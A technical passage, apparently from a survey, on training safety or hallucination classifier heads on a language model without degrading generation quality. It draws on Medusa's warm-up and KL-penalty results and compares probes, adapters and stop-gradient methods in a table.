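Some developers want the head's gradient to reach the backbone, but not while the head is still making large errors. Cai, Li and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Medusa*, which adds heads to speed up text generation. Each extra head predicts a token further ahead, and the model then checks several predictions in one pass, so more accurate predictions make generation faster.

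Training everything together from the start made the replies worse. The first thing Cai and colleagues did about this was to train the heads alone, following Kumar and colleagues' work on feature distortion, before training heads and backbone together. They also gave the backbone and the heads separate learning rates, because the backbone was already well trained and the heads were not, and kept the ordinary next-token loss in the total. The quality scores below are from MT-Bench:

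| Training of Vicuna-7B | Quality | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.17 | none |
| Heads only, backbone frozen | 6.23 | 2.18 times |
| Everything at once | 5.93 | not given |
| Heads first, then everything | 6.18 | 2.83 times |

Joint training produced better heads than training them on a frozen backbone, with no visible loss of quality. *A3C3* (2026) describes the effect as making the backbone more predictable for the heads.

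The quality scores have no error bars, but the frozen model gives a rough idea of the noise. Its weights didn't change, yet it scored 0.06 higher than the original. Training everything at once lowered the score by 0.24, four times as much. The table doesn't show how much the warm-up and the learning rates each contributed to the recovery. The method worked slightly less well on a larger model, Vicuna-13B, where quality fell by 0.14.

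Each of Medusa's heads began as a copy of the language-model head, but its loss was still large at first because it had to predict a later token. A new safety head could cause similar trouble if its early errors are large, even with a sensible starting direction.

Cai and colleagues also found that training with next-token loss on the model's own replies lowered the model's quality, even with no extra heads. They replaced this loss with a KL penalty. This agrees with the hallucination detector's results on a quite different task, and supports the explanation that using sampled tokens as targets causes the problem. The penalty needs the original model's probabilities, which would normally mean keeping a second model in memory. With LoRA adapters, the program can get them from the same model by switching the adapters off.

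### Comparing the methods

The methods differ most in whether the classifier's gradient reaches the weights that write the text:

| Method | What reaches the generator's weights | What stays the same | Cost in detection or computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, frozen backbone | Nothing | Weights, hidden states and text | AUC 0.040 lower than with adapters |
| Larger head, frozen backbone | Nothing | Weights, hidden states and text | Better than a linear probe in two studies |
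| Retrained copy of the last layer | Nothing | Weights, hidden states and text | Close to a fully trained classifier; one extra layer to run |
| Adapters on a separate path | Nothing | Weights and text | No loss expected; a second pass through the model |
| Stop-gradient during fine-tuning | The generation loss only | Whatever a λ = 0 run would keep | About the same as a frozen probe |
| Adapters with a KL penalty | The classifier's gradient and the penalty's | Next-token probabilities on the penalty's text | AUC 0.004 lower than without the penalty |
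| Adapters with next-token loss | The classifier's gradient and the text loss's | Ability to predict the training text | AUC 0.006 lower at equal weights |
| Head warm-up, slower backbone | A smaller gradient from a trained head | No guarantee | Not measured for a safety head |

The drops in detection performance in the rows on linear probes, KL penalties and next-token loss come from one hallucination detector on one model. For a safety head, freezing the backbone may reduce detection performance less on plainly worded requests and more on adversarial ones.

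The sensible order for a developer who only wants a label is a frozen linear probe, then a larger head, then a retrained copy of the last layer. None of these changes the text the model generates, so the chat model doesn't need to be tested again. Adapters with a KL penalty make sense if those detectors miss too much and a second pass through the model would be too slow. Warming up the head first takes little extra compute and works well with the penalty. Gradient surgery or a separate [CLS] token can reduce interference further, but the shared weights still change.

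If the developer wants the head to change the model's behavior, as in PreSafe, a frozen backbone or a stop-gradient would remove that effect entirely. A KL penalty on harmful requests would also work against it, because a new refusal is a large change in the next-token probabilities. The developer could instead apply the penalty only to harmless requests, including ones that sound dangerous, which would help to prevent over-refusal without penalizing new refusals of harmful requests.
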